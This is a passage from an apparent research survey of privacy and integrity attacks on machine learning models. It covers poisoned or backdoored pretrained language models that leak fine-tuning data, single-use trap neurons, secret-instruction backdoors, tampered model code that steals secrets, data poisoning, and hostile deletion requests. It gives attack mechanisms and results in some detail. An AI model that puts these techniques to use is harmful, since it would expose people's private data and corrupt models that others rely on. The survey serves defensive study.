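$$\alpha\,L(\theta; D_{aux}) - (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta; D_{target})$$

*D_target* holds 1,000 images whose membership the attacker wants to know, and *D_aux* holds other images from the same source. The weight α, here 0.5, balances the two. Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on the targets, while the *D_aux* term keeps the model working. The bounded unlearning of Rashid and colleagues differs mainly in that it uses garbled copies of the targets and sets a fixed limit on the ordinary loss.

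The victim then fine-tuned the model on a random half of the dataset. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the share of members that the attacker identified at a 1% false positive rate rose from 18.8% to 50.3%, and the AUC rose from 0.744 to 0.932. On two collections of smaller images, the share rose from 2.6% to 13.1% on one and from 5.9% to 16.4% on the other. This attacker has to do more work after the release than the one in the unlearning study, because the score requires training 16 imitations of the victim's model to learn how its answers differ with and without a given image.

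This worked much less well on language models, so for those Wen and colleagues changed the minus sign to a plus, which makes the released model memorise all the target texts, both members and non-members. They expected fine-tuning to refresh the model's memory of the members, while the model would gradually forget the non-members and its loss on them would rise again.

For the main test, they inserted 1,000 personal records into WikiText-103, each ten times, and chose 500 as targets. They poisoned the smallest version of GPT-Neo, with 125 million weights, then fine-tuned it on this mixture. With plain loss as the score, poisoning raised the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate from 4.9% to 87.4%. After fine-tuning, the clean and poisoned models both had a loss of 3.19 on ordinary text. On a simpler set of invented records, the true positive rate rose from 24.2% to 96.3%.

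A third test hid invented diagnoses among hospital records and used ClinicalBERT, a model trained on medical notes. The rate rose from 2.4% to 93.3%. Before fine-tuning, the poisoned model predicted the hospital's kind of notes far better than the clean one, with a loss of 1.42 against 5.01, so a hospital that tried both would have picked the poisoned one. The poisoned model presumably did better because the attacker had used such notes to protect its ordinary performance.

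LoRA weakened the attack but didn't stop it. The rate on personal records still rose from 2.0% to 32.6%, though with 4-bit QLoRA it rose only from 1.6% to 4.9%. The attack still worked when the victim's service returned only the five most probable tokens at each position; the rate then rose from 2.8% to 44.8%.

The attack also leaked records that the attacker had not targeted. The rate was 66.4% for other records from the same collection, compared with 87.4% for targeted records and 4.9% without poisoning. This makes the attack more practical, because the attacker may need only records that resemble the victim's. (The paper's text prints these rates as 0.664%, 0.874% and 0.049%, but its results table shows that they are fractions.)

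### Why a second team could not reproduce the gain

Rashid and colleagues tried the loss-lowering attack on Llama 2 with news abstracts and found that it worked no better than an ordinary attack on a clean model. The next table compares this result with two others from the same study. They don't say which score they used for the rerun, so the comparison assumes plain loss, as in Wen and colleagues' work.

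| Starting model | Best accuracy | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.8% | 8.2% | 1.0% | 0.795 |
| Loss lowered on candidates | 71.5% | 9.6% | 2.2% | 0.766 |
| Unlearning, character noise | 81.3% | 24.0% | 8.8% | 0.847 |

Lowering the loss made the attacker slightly worse at telling members from non-members overall but slightly better at the strict cutoffs, where it identified 48 members instead of 41. Rashid and colleagues explain that the attack makes the model overfit non-members as well as members. In their plot, both groups ended with low, similar losses, which fits this explanation.

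One team reports a rise from 4.9% to 87.4%, and the other reports a rise from 8.2% to 9.6%. Both results could be right, because the experiments differ in almost everything the attack depends on.

The attack requires the model to keep remembering the members and to forget the non-members. Remembering was much easier for Wen and colleagues' victim model because its training data contained ten copies of each record, whereas the news abstracts apparently appeared once each. Forgetting was probably easier too, because that model trained mainly on Wikipedia text, which does little to keep strangers' phone numbers in memory. The other victim model trained on 20,000 news abstracts, which may have kept it good at predicting abstracts in general, including the non-members.

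The length of fine-tuning could also matter. If the released model already predicts every candidate almost perfectly, the factor 1 − *p* is close to zero, and fine-tuning on a member hardly changes the model's loss on it. The gap then has to come from forgetting, which takes time. In the extreme version of this, the toy case with three weights, the attacker trains until the error on both texts is zero. The victim's training on the member then changes nothing, and the two texts remain impossible to tell apart. Rashid and colleagues' victim made at most 3,125 updates with a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Wen and colleagues used a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the attack still worked in one test with 20,000 training steps.

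Size is a less convincing explanation. Llama 2 has 56 times as many weights as the small GPT-Neo, and a larger model may retain non-members for longer. But Wen and colleagues also found clear gains on six other language models with up to 2.7 billion weights. Li and colleagues warned in their survey of fine-tuning attacks that nobody had shown that the method transfers to larger models. The rerun is some evidence that it doesn't, though only for one model and one kind of text.

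Rashid and colleagues also don't report how long they trained the poisoned model, or whether they kept the term that protects ordinary performance. Wen and colleagues poisoned theirs for 3,000 steps, and their attack could easily look weak under settings that someone else chose.

A much closer comparison was possible, because the larger GPT-Neo in the unlearning study is also one of the six extra models in the other study, and both teams took personal records from the same public collection. Rerunning the attack with that model and collection, once with one copy of each record and once with ten, would have shown whether repetition explains the conflict.

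The evidence so far suggests that neither attack is better in general. Unlearning clearly did better on news. On personal records, with plain loss as the score, unlearning raised the true positive rate of the larger GPT-Neo from 4.6% to 10.6%, much less than the rise from 4.9% to 87.4% on the smaller one. The clean rates are nearly the same, so the difference is unlikely to come from the records being easier to identify even without an attack. However, repetition could have helped the poisoned model much more than the clean one.

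### Warming a model up with similar texts

The leakage of untargeted records suggests that Wen and colleagues' model learned more than the individual target texts. If it had already learned what such records look like, more of the fine-tuning could go into memorising the names and numbers. In *PreCurious*, Liu and colleagues exploit this effect deliberately. Their attacker trains a clean model on texts similar to the victim's and releases it. The victim then fine-tunes a model that has already learned the style and vocabulary, so more of the training goes into memorising specific details.

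The experiments used GPT-2 with company emails, medical texts and financial news. The victim trained for 20 passes, using full fine-tuning, LoRA or adapters, which are small trainable networks inserted between the frozen layers of a model. The table gives the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. The attacker's score always compared the victim's model with one trained on the attacker's texts, so the clean baseline also used a strong score.

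| Fine-tuning | Emails, clean | Emails, warmed up | Medical, clean | Medical, warmed up | Financial, clean | Financial, warmed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 14.2% | 30.2% | 90.2% | 100% | 66.5% | 100% |
| LoRA | 3.1% | 17.4% | 26.6% | 52.7% | 36.7% | 98.0% |
| Adapters | 8.5% | 16.2% | 11.5% | 92.3% | 16.6% | 96.9% |

In the unlearning study, LoRA reduced leakage more than poisoning increased it. That doesn't reliably hold here. On emails and financial news, a warmed-up model with LoRA leaked more than a clean model with full fine-tuning. The effect doesn't seem to need as many as twenty passes. When the victim trained adapters on a larger version of GPT-2 for only five passes over the medical texts, the rate still rose from 24.7% to 74.0%.

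Warming up also improves the model. With LoRA on emails, validation perplexity was 20.1 from the clean start and 17.1 from the warmed-up one. This makes the warmed-up model attractive, but it also complicates the comparison of leakage, because a victim who started from the clean model and wanted the same quality might train for longer and leak more as a result.

The attack's success depends heavily on the score the attacker uses. In a test with a lighter warm-up and plain loss as the score, the AUC on emails was 0.553, compared with 0.550 when training started from a clean model. An attacker who can query the victim's model but has no suitable model to compare it with would gain almost nothing from the tampering.

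The attack doesn't depend on passages that occur in both the attacker's texts and the private dataset. It worked better when Liu and colleagues removed all such overlaps from the attacker's texts than when they kept only the overlaps. They also tested an attacker who had the private emails with the addresses and phone numbers blanked out, as an organisation might publish them. Warming up a model on these redacted emails let the attacker recover three email addresses, even though the victim fine-tuned with differential privacy.

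Liu and colleagues tried to hide the warm-up by restoring the output layer to its original weights, which should make the model look more like the clean one. They describe the resulting attack as weaker but still effective, though their figures are more erratic than that. On medical texts with adapters, the disguised model leaked less than the clean one, with 2.7% of members identified compared with 11.5%. With LoRA, it leaked more than the undisguised model, with 93.9% identified compared with 52.7%.

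### Why the stopping rule matters

As an invented example, suppose a warmed-up model reaches the victim's target quality after two passes over the private data, a clean model after four, and a deliberately weakened model after eight. If the victim always trains for six passes, the warmed-up model should leak most, because it trains for four more passes after it has learned the data's general pattern. The clean model trains for only two more, and the weakened model does not reach the target quality.

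If the victim instead stops training as soon as the model is good enough, the three models train on each private text two, four and eight times. The weakened model should then leak most, because it has had the most chances to memorise each text.

Liu and colleagues found this reversal when they trained one copy of GPT-2 on the attacker's emails for one pass and another for five, then fine-tuned both with adapters. The five-pass model leaked more after the same number of fine-tuning passes, but the one-pass model leaked more when the two were compared at the same validation perplexity.

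An attacker can also deliberately weaken a model by first training it on similar texts and then multiplying some of the weights in its attention layers by a number such as 0.1. Attention layers determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. The victim then needs more training to reach a given perplexity, and must choose between a poor model and a leaky one. Weakening a clean model without this initial training was less effective.

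Knowing the victim's fine-tuning method helps the attacker a lot. The standard version of the held-back model prepares the weights for a particular kind of add-on, and the best weights to shrink differed between LoRA and adapters. An attacker can try to influence the victim's choice of method by publishing a tutorial with the model.

Unlearning seems closer to holding a model back than to warming it up, since it raises the loss on texts similar to those the victim will use. But it is much gentler than shrinking attention weights, which harms the model broadly and, on emails, produced an abnormal result in one of Liu and colleagues' own checks. Unlearning also changes the model's response to particular texts, whereas holding back affects a whole type of text.

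Rashid and colleagues used early stopping, which is close to the second rule but not identical, because a weakened model might stop improving before it reaches the clean model's quality. If unlearning works mainly by delaying the victim, an attacker who expects the victim to train for a fixed number of passes would do better to warm the model up.

### Neurons that trap a training record

All the attacks so far make memorisation more likely. In *Privacy Backdoors: Stealing Data with Corrupted Pretrained Models*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) instead set the weights so that training writes a whole record into them.

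A simple neuron takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies them by weights *w*, adds a constant *b* and outputs the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. When a record *x̂* makes the neuron fire, an ordinary training step changes its weights and constant by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\, g\, \hat{x}, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta\, g$$

where η is the step size and *g* measures how strongly the loss depends on the neuron's output. Dividing the first change by the second gives *x̂*. For example, if the record is (0.2, 0.9) and η*g* is 10, the weights change by −2 and −9 and the constant by −10. The two divisions return 0.2 and 0.9. The attacker set the original weights, so anyone who gives the attacker the final ones has also given them the changes.

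But fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, and later records would overwrite the first. The neuron therefore has to switch itself off after one use. For any later input *x*, the sum that decides whether it fires becomes

$$(w \cdot x + b) - \eta\, g\,(\hat{x}\cdot x + 1)$$

If *g* is large and positive, and the inputs are scaled so that the last bracket is always positive, the sum is now negative for every input. The neuron then outputs zero and its gradient is zero, so its weights don't change for the rest of training.

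Feng and Tramèr make *g* large by connecting the neuron to the model's output through a very large weight. When the trap fires, it overwhelms the rest of the model and produces an effectively random answer. If that answer is wrong, the training step pushes the neuron's output down hard and shuts the trap. With 1,000 possible answers, this happens 99.9% of the time. If the answer happens to be right, the step pushes the other way, and the trap stays open and keeps firing. In a large model, this can ruin the whole fine-tuning run.

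The attacker needs only a rough idea of the private data, enough to choose how often each trap fires. With 20,000 records in batches of 32, a trap should fire for more than one record in 20,000 but far fewer than one in 32. A trap that fires too often captures a blend of several records from the same batch.

In a small image classifier with 64 traps, most recovered pictures were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Feng and Tramèr then adapted the design to two widely used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They used part of each model's internal space for the traps and added a mechanism to capture all the words of a sentence together. They recovered some questions nearly word for word from BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify questions.

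These results are for a victim who trains a classifier and updates every weight with plain gradient descent. The traps reduce the model's accuracy, and the reported results include only runs in which the model kept working. Most importantly, the attacker must be able to read the fine-tuned weights, which a company that keeps its model on its own servers and only answers queries would not provide.

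Rashid and colleagues therefore say that this attack, unlike theirs, needs the final weights. That is true for recovering records from language models, but Feng and Tramèr also describe a trap for a single known record that needs only queries. The trap activates only for that record, so a clear change in the model's answer to it after fine-tuning proves that the record was in the fine-tuning data. For small image networks, they could also recover whole records with fewer than 10,000 queries. This requires feeding the model arbitrary lists of numbers, which a text-only service doesn't allow.

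Traps make more sense in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, because the organisations already send their weight changes to a central server. In *From Efficiency to Leakage*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let that server supply a tampered adapter. The usual optimisers for language models include momentum, which would blur a trapped text, so they arranged for each trap to change only once. They recovered 59% to 79% of the training texts from models including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, although the server saw only the sum of all participants' changes. The attacker still needs those changes, so the method would not help someone who uploads a model and later gets only query access.

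### Teaching a model to repeat its training queries

The attack in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) requires neither the weights nor any of the victim's texts. The victim fine-tunes a chat model on pairs of queries and answers, and the attacker wants the queries. These can be the most valuable part of the data, because anyone who has them can get new answers from another model.

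Before release, the attacker uses their own data to train the model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a training query that begins with a given word. The attacker also trains the model to refuse when it has seen no such query. After the victim fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it repeat queries from the victim's data.

This works because many training tools compute the loss on the query as well as the answer, so the model learns to predict the victim's queries. These queries are normally hard to extract because a chat model responds to queries instead of producing them, but the secret instruction makes extraction possible. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing the words the model produced after "Please" with those it had learned to predict in users' queries. The difference between the two distributions, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.61 without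 the backdoor to 0.11 with it.

The experiments used models with 3 to 32 billion weights and two sets of 5,000 training examples. In the best realistic case, the attacker recovered 76.3% of the queries word for word. When the attacker knew every opening word in the private data, the figure reached 94.9%. On one model with 7 billion weights, the same instruction recovered 39.6% of queries with the backdoor and 9.1% without it. Scores on two general benchmarks did not fall.

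The attacker doesn't need to know the opening words in advance, because a few common ones begin most queries. The 50 most frequent opening words in public datasets covered 88.5% of the queries in one private dataset and 96.4% in the other. But the attack requires many requests. Zhang and colleagues sampled 2,000 replies for each word, or up to 100,000 for 50 words. Some of the replies were made up, but queries that come up repeatedly are more likely to be real.

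Unlearning makes the model memorise more, while the secret instruction makes it easier to extract what the model has already memorised. That may be why the secret instruction recovers so much more, though the comparison is loose. It is limited mainly by its dependence on the victim's training code. Computing the loss only on the answers would remove the basis for the attack, whereas unlearning works on any text that the model learns to predict.

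### Merging and tampered code

An attacker can also act after the private training is over. Developers often merge models by averaging or adding up their weight changes, for example to give a customer-service model mathematical skill. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs*, trained a model to fill in blanked-out personal details from its own training data, and disguised it as a specialist in mathematics, medicine or programming. When a victim merges this model with one trained on private data, the merged model can fill in personal details from the victim's data too.

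On company emails with a small Llama 3.2, the attacker's instruction recovered 3.3% of the details before merging and 27.4% afterwards. But a standard extraction attack on the unmerged model already recovered 17.4%, so the gain from merging is better measured as ten percentage points. The attacker also needs the text around each missing detail. *Merger-as-a-Stealer* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar attack in which the attacker asks the merged model directly for a chosen person's details.

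Some attackers alter the code that comes with a model instead of its weights. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hide instructions in this code. During fine-tuning, the instructions search for passwords, access keys and similar strings, and make the model memorise them in a form the attacker can later request. With LoRA fine-tuning and only query access, the attack recovered over 98% of the test secrets exactly. Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that attacks through weights alone miss such secrets because the secrets are rare, look random and don't follow a predictable phrase.

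*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that hides similar code in a training tool. The code copies private images into selected weights and stops training from changing those weights. If the victim publishes the model, the attacker recovers the images. In a test with developers, 93.3% failed to notice the malicious code.

A victim can avoid both attacks by running only code they trust, but Li, Zhou and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to allow code supplied with the model to run.

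### How unlearning compares

Wen and colleagues' attacker has almost the same knowledge and access as the unlearning attacker, while the query-repeating attacker needs none of the private texts. But the unlearning attack takes far fewer updates than Wen and colleagues' attack, and its extraction version needs only the model's ordinary replies.

An attacker who has the exact texts and only wants to know who trained on them could either raise or lower the loss, and the evidence doesn't yet show which works better. An attacker who wants to extract unknown data from a chat model would do much better with a secret instruction. The figures in the table come from different models, datasets and numbers of repetitions, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. Membership percentages are true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate, first for a clean model and then for a tampered one.

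| Attack | What the attacker does | Knowledge of the private data | Access afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (Rashid and colleagues) | Raises the loss on garbled copies | Candidate texts, or their openings | Losses, or replies for extraction | Llama 2, personal records: 19.2% → 56.6% |
| Raising the loss (Wen and colleagues) | Raises the loss on exact images | Candidate images and similar ones | Model's confidence | CLIP, ImageNet: 18.8% → 50.3% |
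| Lowering the loss (Wen and colleagues) | Makes the model memorise candidates | Candidate texts; similar ones also leaked | Losses | Small GPT-Neo, personal records: 4.9% → 87.4%. Rerun on Llama 2, news: 8.2% → 9.6% |
| Warming up (Liu and colleagues) | Trains on similar texts | Similar texts | Losses | GPT-2 with LoRA, emails: 3.1% → 17.4% |
| Holding back (Liu and colleagues) | Trains on similar texts, then weakens the model | Similar texts; the fine-tuning method helps | Losses | More leakage at the same perplexity |
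| Data traps (Feng and Tramèr) | Builds single-use neurons | A rough idea of the inputs | Final weights; queries for membership | Dozens of whole records |
| Query repetition (Zhang and colleagues) | Teaches a secret instruction | None; opening words help | Replies | Up to 76.3% of 5,000 queries |
| Malicious merging (Guo and colleagues) | Supplies a model to merge after training | Text around each missing detail | Replies | Llama 3.2, details in emails: 17.4% → 27.4% with the best attack on each |
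| Tampered code (Li, Zhou and colleagues) | Changes training through the model's code | The format of the secrets | Replies | Over 98% of test secrets |

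## Poisoned training data and hostile deletion requests

An attacker who can't get a victim to use a tampered model may still be able to add records to the victim's training data or ask the victim to delete some. Adding records can expose other people's data, much as unlearning does. Attackers who send deletion requests usually want to make the model give wrong answers rather than expose data.

### Adding records so that other people's leak

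In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr and colleagues study an attacker who adds a few records to a dataset that also holds other people's. The attacker does this once, takes no other part in the training, and can then only query the finished model. The attacker wants to find out whether a particular record, the target, is among the other people's data.

The attacker needs a model whose answers depend as much as possible on whether the original target record was in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues call this dependence the target's influence, and they distinguish it from memorisation. If the attacker adds many copies of the target, the model memorises the record whether or not the original was there, so its answers no longer reveal whether the original was present.

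They illustrate the idea with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by finding the *k* most similar training images and taking a majority vote of their labels. Suppose *k* is 5 and the target is a picture of a cat. The attacker adds four exact copies to the training data, two labelled "cat" and two labelled "dog", and a fifth, very slightly altered copy labelled "dog". If the original is in the training data, it and the four exact copies are the five nearest images, and "cat" wins by three votes to two. If it isn't, the altered copy is the fifth nearest image, and "dog" wins by three to two. A single query therefore reveals with certainty whether the original is in the training data, provided no other training image is as close to the target as the altered copy.

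A neural network has no such tie-break, so Tramèr and colleagues added copies of the target that all had the same wrong label. The model learns to give the correct label a low probability, *p*. If the correctly labelled original is also in the training data, training on it changes the model a lot, because the factor 1 − *p* is large.

In a test on 250 random images from CIFAR-10, adding eight mislabelled copies of each target raised the share of members that the attacker identified, at a 0.1% false positive rate, from 7% to 59%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, poisoning raised the share from 22% to 69%. Attacking all 250 targets at once lowered the models' accuracy from 92% to 88%, but an attacker with one target would add only eight images and should reduce accuracy far less.

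Poisoning helped most with the images that were otherwise hardest to identify, so an attacker can still expose an unremarkable record by targeting it. Among the safest 5% of images, adding four mislabelled copies of each raised the share identified from 0.1% to 43%. Poisoning made little difference to the most exposed 5%, of which 73% were identified even without it.

Poisoning also reduces the attacker's work after training. A strong attack normally requires building many imitations of the victim's model to learn how confident a model usually is about each image. With sixteen mislabelled copies, an attacker who skipped this step and used one cutoff for every image still identified 43% of members, compared with 0.1% without poisoning. When the attacker had a similar image instead of the exact one, the success rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6.

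### Secrets in language models

Language models train on text that has no labels to falsify, so Tramèr and colleagues instead falsified what followed a passage. They trained small versions of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text containing six-digit secrets, each placed after a passage of 125 tokens. The attacker, who knew the passage, added 64 copies of it to the training data, each followed by zeros in place of the secret. This raised the secret's average exposure from 7.4 to 9.2 bits, so the attacker needed roughly a third as many guesses to find it.

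The much larger fall described earlier, to a median of 230 guesses, also required the attacker to choose the text before the secret, which Tramèr and colleagues call a strong assumption. Secrets leaked more when they followed text that the model predicted badly, such as computer code or random tokens. An attacker might control the preceding text by designing the form in which users enter their details, or by sending the victim a message just before the victim writes down the secret.

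### What unlearning shares with data poisoning

The idea of influence fits the unlearning attack quite well. In the earlier toy case with three weights, unlearning both texts widened the gap between the model's predictions for the member and the non-member from 0.5 to 0.65, although the model fitted the member perfectly both times. Gradient ascent and mislabelling both make the correct answer less likely, so learning it changes the model more.

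Mislabelled copies of a target example stay in the dataset and push the model away from the correct label throughout training. For one picture of a ship, models trained without mislabelled copies gave the correct label a probability of at least 99.98%, whether or not they had trained on the picture. With sixteen mislabelled copies, the probability was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the picture was in the training data, and at most 2.4% if it wasn't. The attacker can now tell whether the picture was in the training data, but the loss is much higher in both cases.

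In the experiments by Rashid and colleagues, members' losses ended lower than when training started from an untampered model. The unlearning is finished before training begins, so nothing in the victim's dataset counteracts the private texts. This accounts for why the losses can recover, but not why they fall further than usual, so influence is probably only part of the explanation.

Wen and colleagues made a language model memorise every candidate before release. Their attack can work if the model later forgets the non-members, since nothing in the victim's data reinforces what it learned about them. This differs from the mistake of adding extra copies to the training data, because the model would train on those copies again in every pass.

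Tramèr and colleagues' attack on secrets in text makes a false ending more likely, while Rashid and colleagues' makes false endings less likely, probably because the attackers use the model differently. Tramèr and colleagues' attacker, in *Truth Serum*, ranks all one million possible numbers, so it does little harm if the zeros come first. Rashid and colleagues' attacker needs the model to write out the real ending, and a model that had seen the passage 64 times with zeros after it would probably write zeros.

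The attacks also suit different attackers. Poisoning the data works even if the victim trains a model from scratch, but the attacker has to get records into the dataset, where the victim could find them. Sixty-four copies of one passage are fairly easy to spot, and Tramèr and colleagues didn't try to hide them. An attacker who poisons the weights doesn't have to alter the dataset, but has to get the victim to choose the poisoned model.

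### Ordinary backdoors don't help

A conventional backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Backdoors barely affect accuracy on normal inputs, so they would appeal to an attacker if they also increased leakage.

*Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?* (Goto, Ashizawa and colleagues, 2023) compared four kinds of backdoor with *Truth Serum* on CIFAR-10, adding the same number of images in each case. The clean model had a membership AUC of 0.60. Adding a single mislabelled copy of each target, as in *Truth Serum*, raised it to 0.92, while accuracy fell from 90.9% to 85.9%. With BadNets, a standard backdoor, accuracy stayed at 90.9% and the AUC was 0.57, and with TaCT, a stealthier backdoor, the AUC was 0.52.

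These two results are convincing for this dataset, because both backdoors worked and still didn't increase leakage. The other two designs need far more poisoned images than the experiment used, and they barely worked. With one of them, the model responded to the trigger only 16% of the time and its accuracy fell to 43%, so we can learn little from that design's failure to increase leakage.

Goto and colleagues conclude that triggers don't affect how the model treats clean images. This makes sense, since the model can learn that a cat with the trigger pattern is a "dog" without becoming less sure about the same cat without it. If an attacker mislabels the unaltered picture instead, the model can't learn the wrong label without becoming less sure about that picture. To make private records leak, an attacker has to change how the model responds to the records themselves, and unlearning noisy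 copies of them may do this.

### Deletion requests that make a model worse

An attacker who can't add training data may still be able to have some removed. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) measured how much damage 25 deletions can do to an image classifier. It compared retraining from scratch with two approximate methods. Fisher unlearning adds noise to each weight, in an amount that depends on how much that weight matters to the predictions. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted images and shifts them accordingly.

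The table gives the accuracy of the resulting models. In the first three rows, the 25 images came from a single class. In the last row, Jasiorski and colleagues picked the 25 images using the model's scores, as an attacker with access to the model could.

| Images | No deletion | Retrained | Fisher | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.0% | 98.9% | 84.3% | 90.9% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 91.5% | 91.0% | 61.7% | 80.3% |
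| Animal faces (AFHQ) | 99.3% | 99.4% | 95.9% | 91.3% |
| MNIST, images picked by score | 99.0% | 98.7% | 82.4% | 10.9% |

An accuracy of 10.9% on ten digits is about what guessing would give. Retraining lost almost no accuracy, so the approximate methods caused most of the damage. Fisher unlearning failed even without an attacker. When Jasiorski and colleagues used it to delete a random 5% of the images, it reduced all three classifiers to roughly chance accuracy, so ordinary customers' deletion requests could cause the same collapse by accident.

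An operator would notice such a collapse and could usually repair it. In the first three rows, one more pass over suitable training data brought every model to within a percentage point of the retrained model. In the last row, the ruined model recovered to only 75%.

Jasiorski and colleagues also describe earlier work in which attackers lowered a classifier's accuracy by requesting the deletion of data it had never trained on. This attack is the closest to bounded unlearning, where the model normally never trained on the forgotten texts either. A company could block such requests by keeping a digital fingerprint of every training record and rejecting requests that match none, but that check doesn't stop attackers who run the unlearning on their own computers.

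### Requests with a hidden purpose

A more careful attacker would leave most of the model intact. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how someone might damage a language model's knowledge of a subject without naming it in a deletion request. A model's representations of two subjects may overlap even if the subjects have nothing obvious in common. The attacker looks for subjects whose representations overlap with the target's and asks the company to remove those instead.

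In one test, Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about demographic groups, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 1. After gradient ascent on the overlapping subjects, the average score for the targeted groups fell from 0.85 to 0.28. Across all models and topics, scores fell by 0.33 for the targets and by 0.08 for unrelated subjects. Requesting the same number of random deletions lowered the targets' scores by only 0.05. The attacker doesn't need the company's weights, because a related open model was good enough to find the overlaps.

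The attacker needs many subjects to choose from when requesting removals. In the experiments, the attacker could choose any of 10,000 to 100,000 entries from a public database. Deletion laws mainly give people rights over their own data, so a company that let people delete only their own data would leave a single attacker with very little to choose from.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, attack models that write out their reasoning before answering. A wrong answer after correct reasoning would look suspicious, so the attacker wants the reasoning to support the wrong answer. In their example, a model that had correctly classified a sentence as negative classified it as positive after the deletions, and its reasoning cited favourable words such as "superior" as evidence.

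The attacker first writes the false reasoning and answer they want the model to give. They then calculate, for each training example, whether unlearning it would push the weights towards that reply, and request the deletion of the most useful ones. In a stronger version, they add 20 chosen tokens to each text they submit. With requests covering 5% of the training data, this version succeeded about three times as often as one that added random tokens. The test used only 20 target sentences, so one result changes the success rate by five percentage points. The stronger version also depends on the company accepting texts that differ from its own records.

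### Requests that switch on a backdoor

Some attackers combine poisoned data with deletion requests. In earlier designs, the attacker adds samples that create a backdoor, along with others that cancel it out. The model looks normal until the attacker requests that the cancelling samples be deleted.

An operator might spot those samples when the request arrives. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025) therefore have the attacker request the deletion of clean images only. Suppose the attacker wants the model to label any picture containing a nearly invisible pattern as "ship". They add the pattern to some pictures of ships and some of another class, say frogs, without changing any labels. Because the pattern appears with both labels, the model associates it only weakly with ships. The attacker then requests the deletion of frog pictures without the pattern.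 As the model forgets frogs, it retains only the pattern's association with ships.

The attacker poisoned about 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 28.3% of the time before the deletion (39.1% in another of the paper's results), 78.6% after gradient ascent and 92.7% after Fisher unlearning. Accuracy on the remaining classes fell by less than five percentage points with both methods.

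All five unlearning methods that Arazzi and colleagues tested are approximate, and retraining from scratch might not activate the backdoor. The attacker asks to delete only the clean frog images, so the frog images with the pattern would stay in the training data and still keep the trigger from working.

This attack reverses the two stages of the one by Rashid and colleagues. The victim trains on poisoned data first and the forgetting then activates the harm, whereas in their attack the victim's training activates it after the forgetting. The goals also differ, because these deletion requests damage the model's integrity, making it give wrong answers, and none of them reveals anyone's data. In each case, the company that operates the model carries out the forgetting itself.

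### Deletion can expose the data that stays

Deleting records can also harm privacy, including that of people who never requested a deletion. One reason is the privacy onion effect. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers measured how easily an attack could identify each training record, removed the most exposed records, and measured again. Some previously safe records were now exposed, like a new outer layer of an onion.

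This fits *Truth Serum*, since whether a record is unusual depends on the others around it. Adding mislabelled copies of a record makes it stand out, and deleting the outliers can do the same. To exploit the effect of deletion, an attacker would have to get the most exposed records deleted, and those would mostly belong to other people.

*Dual-View Inference Attack* needs no special choice of records. The attacker requests the deletion of some data, queries the model before and after, and measures how much the probability of the correct label changes for each image of interest. The model stays confident about images it has memorised, while its confidence in images it never saw varies more. To estimate these changes, the attacker trains imitations of both models and fits one bell curve to the changes for images in the training data and another to the changes for images outside it. The attacker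 then classifies each image of interest by which curve makes its observed change more likely.

In the main tests, the operator retrained the classifier without 5% of its data. The figures are the attacker's accuracy in distinguishing 500 retained images from 500 that had never been in the training data. For the single-model columns, the attacker used the same method with one model's confidence instead of the change in confidence.

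| Dataset and network | Before deletion only | After deletion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ALLCNN | 82.2% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 84.2% | 85.8% | 93.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN), ALLCNN | 68.7% | 69.6% | 82.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN), ResNet18 | 70.0% | 70.2% | 82.1% |

Most of the gain comes from having two models to compare; the deletion by itself raised the attack's accuracy by less than two points. After retraining, ResNet18's accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images fell from 81.3% to 67.1%, a surprisingly large drop for losing 5% of the data. That drop could have exaggerated the changes for non-members. But on the house numbers, the model's accuracy fell by less than a point and the gain from comparing models was even larger, so the attack doesn't depend on such a drop.

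The attack may not depend on deletion. Two models trained separately on the same data differ by chance, and they probably differ more on images that neither has memorised. Comparing them might therefore also reveal which images were in the training data. Running the attack on such a pair would show how much deletion adds.

Fu and colleagues' attack, TC-UMIA, uses the same two models to sort records into three groups: deleted, retained and never used. It compares the probabilities that the two models assign to a record's correct label. The probability should be high in both models for a retained record and lower in both for an unused one. For a deleted record, it should be high before the deletion and lower afterwards. The attacker feeds the two probabilities, or their sum and difference, to a small classifier trained on imitations of the victim's models.

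Its overall score (F1, which here equals the share of records it sorts correctly) ranged from 56.9% to 95.6% for the ResNet-18 image classifiers, where guessing would give 33%. The score was only 37.5%, barely above guessing, when neither the original nor the unlearned CIFAR-10 model overfitted much.

Fu and colleagues report that the attack recognises up to 22.7 percentage points more of the retained records than the best attack on the original model alone. An attacker who has both models could instead attack only the unlearned one, and compared with that, the largest gain is about 12 points.

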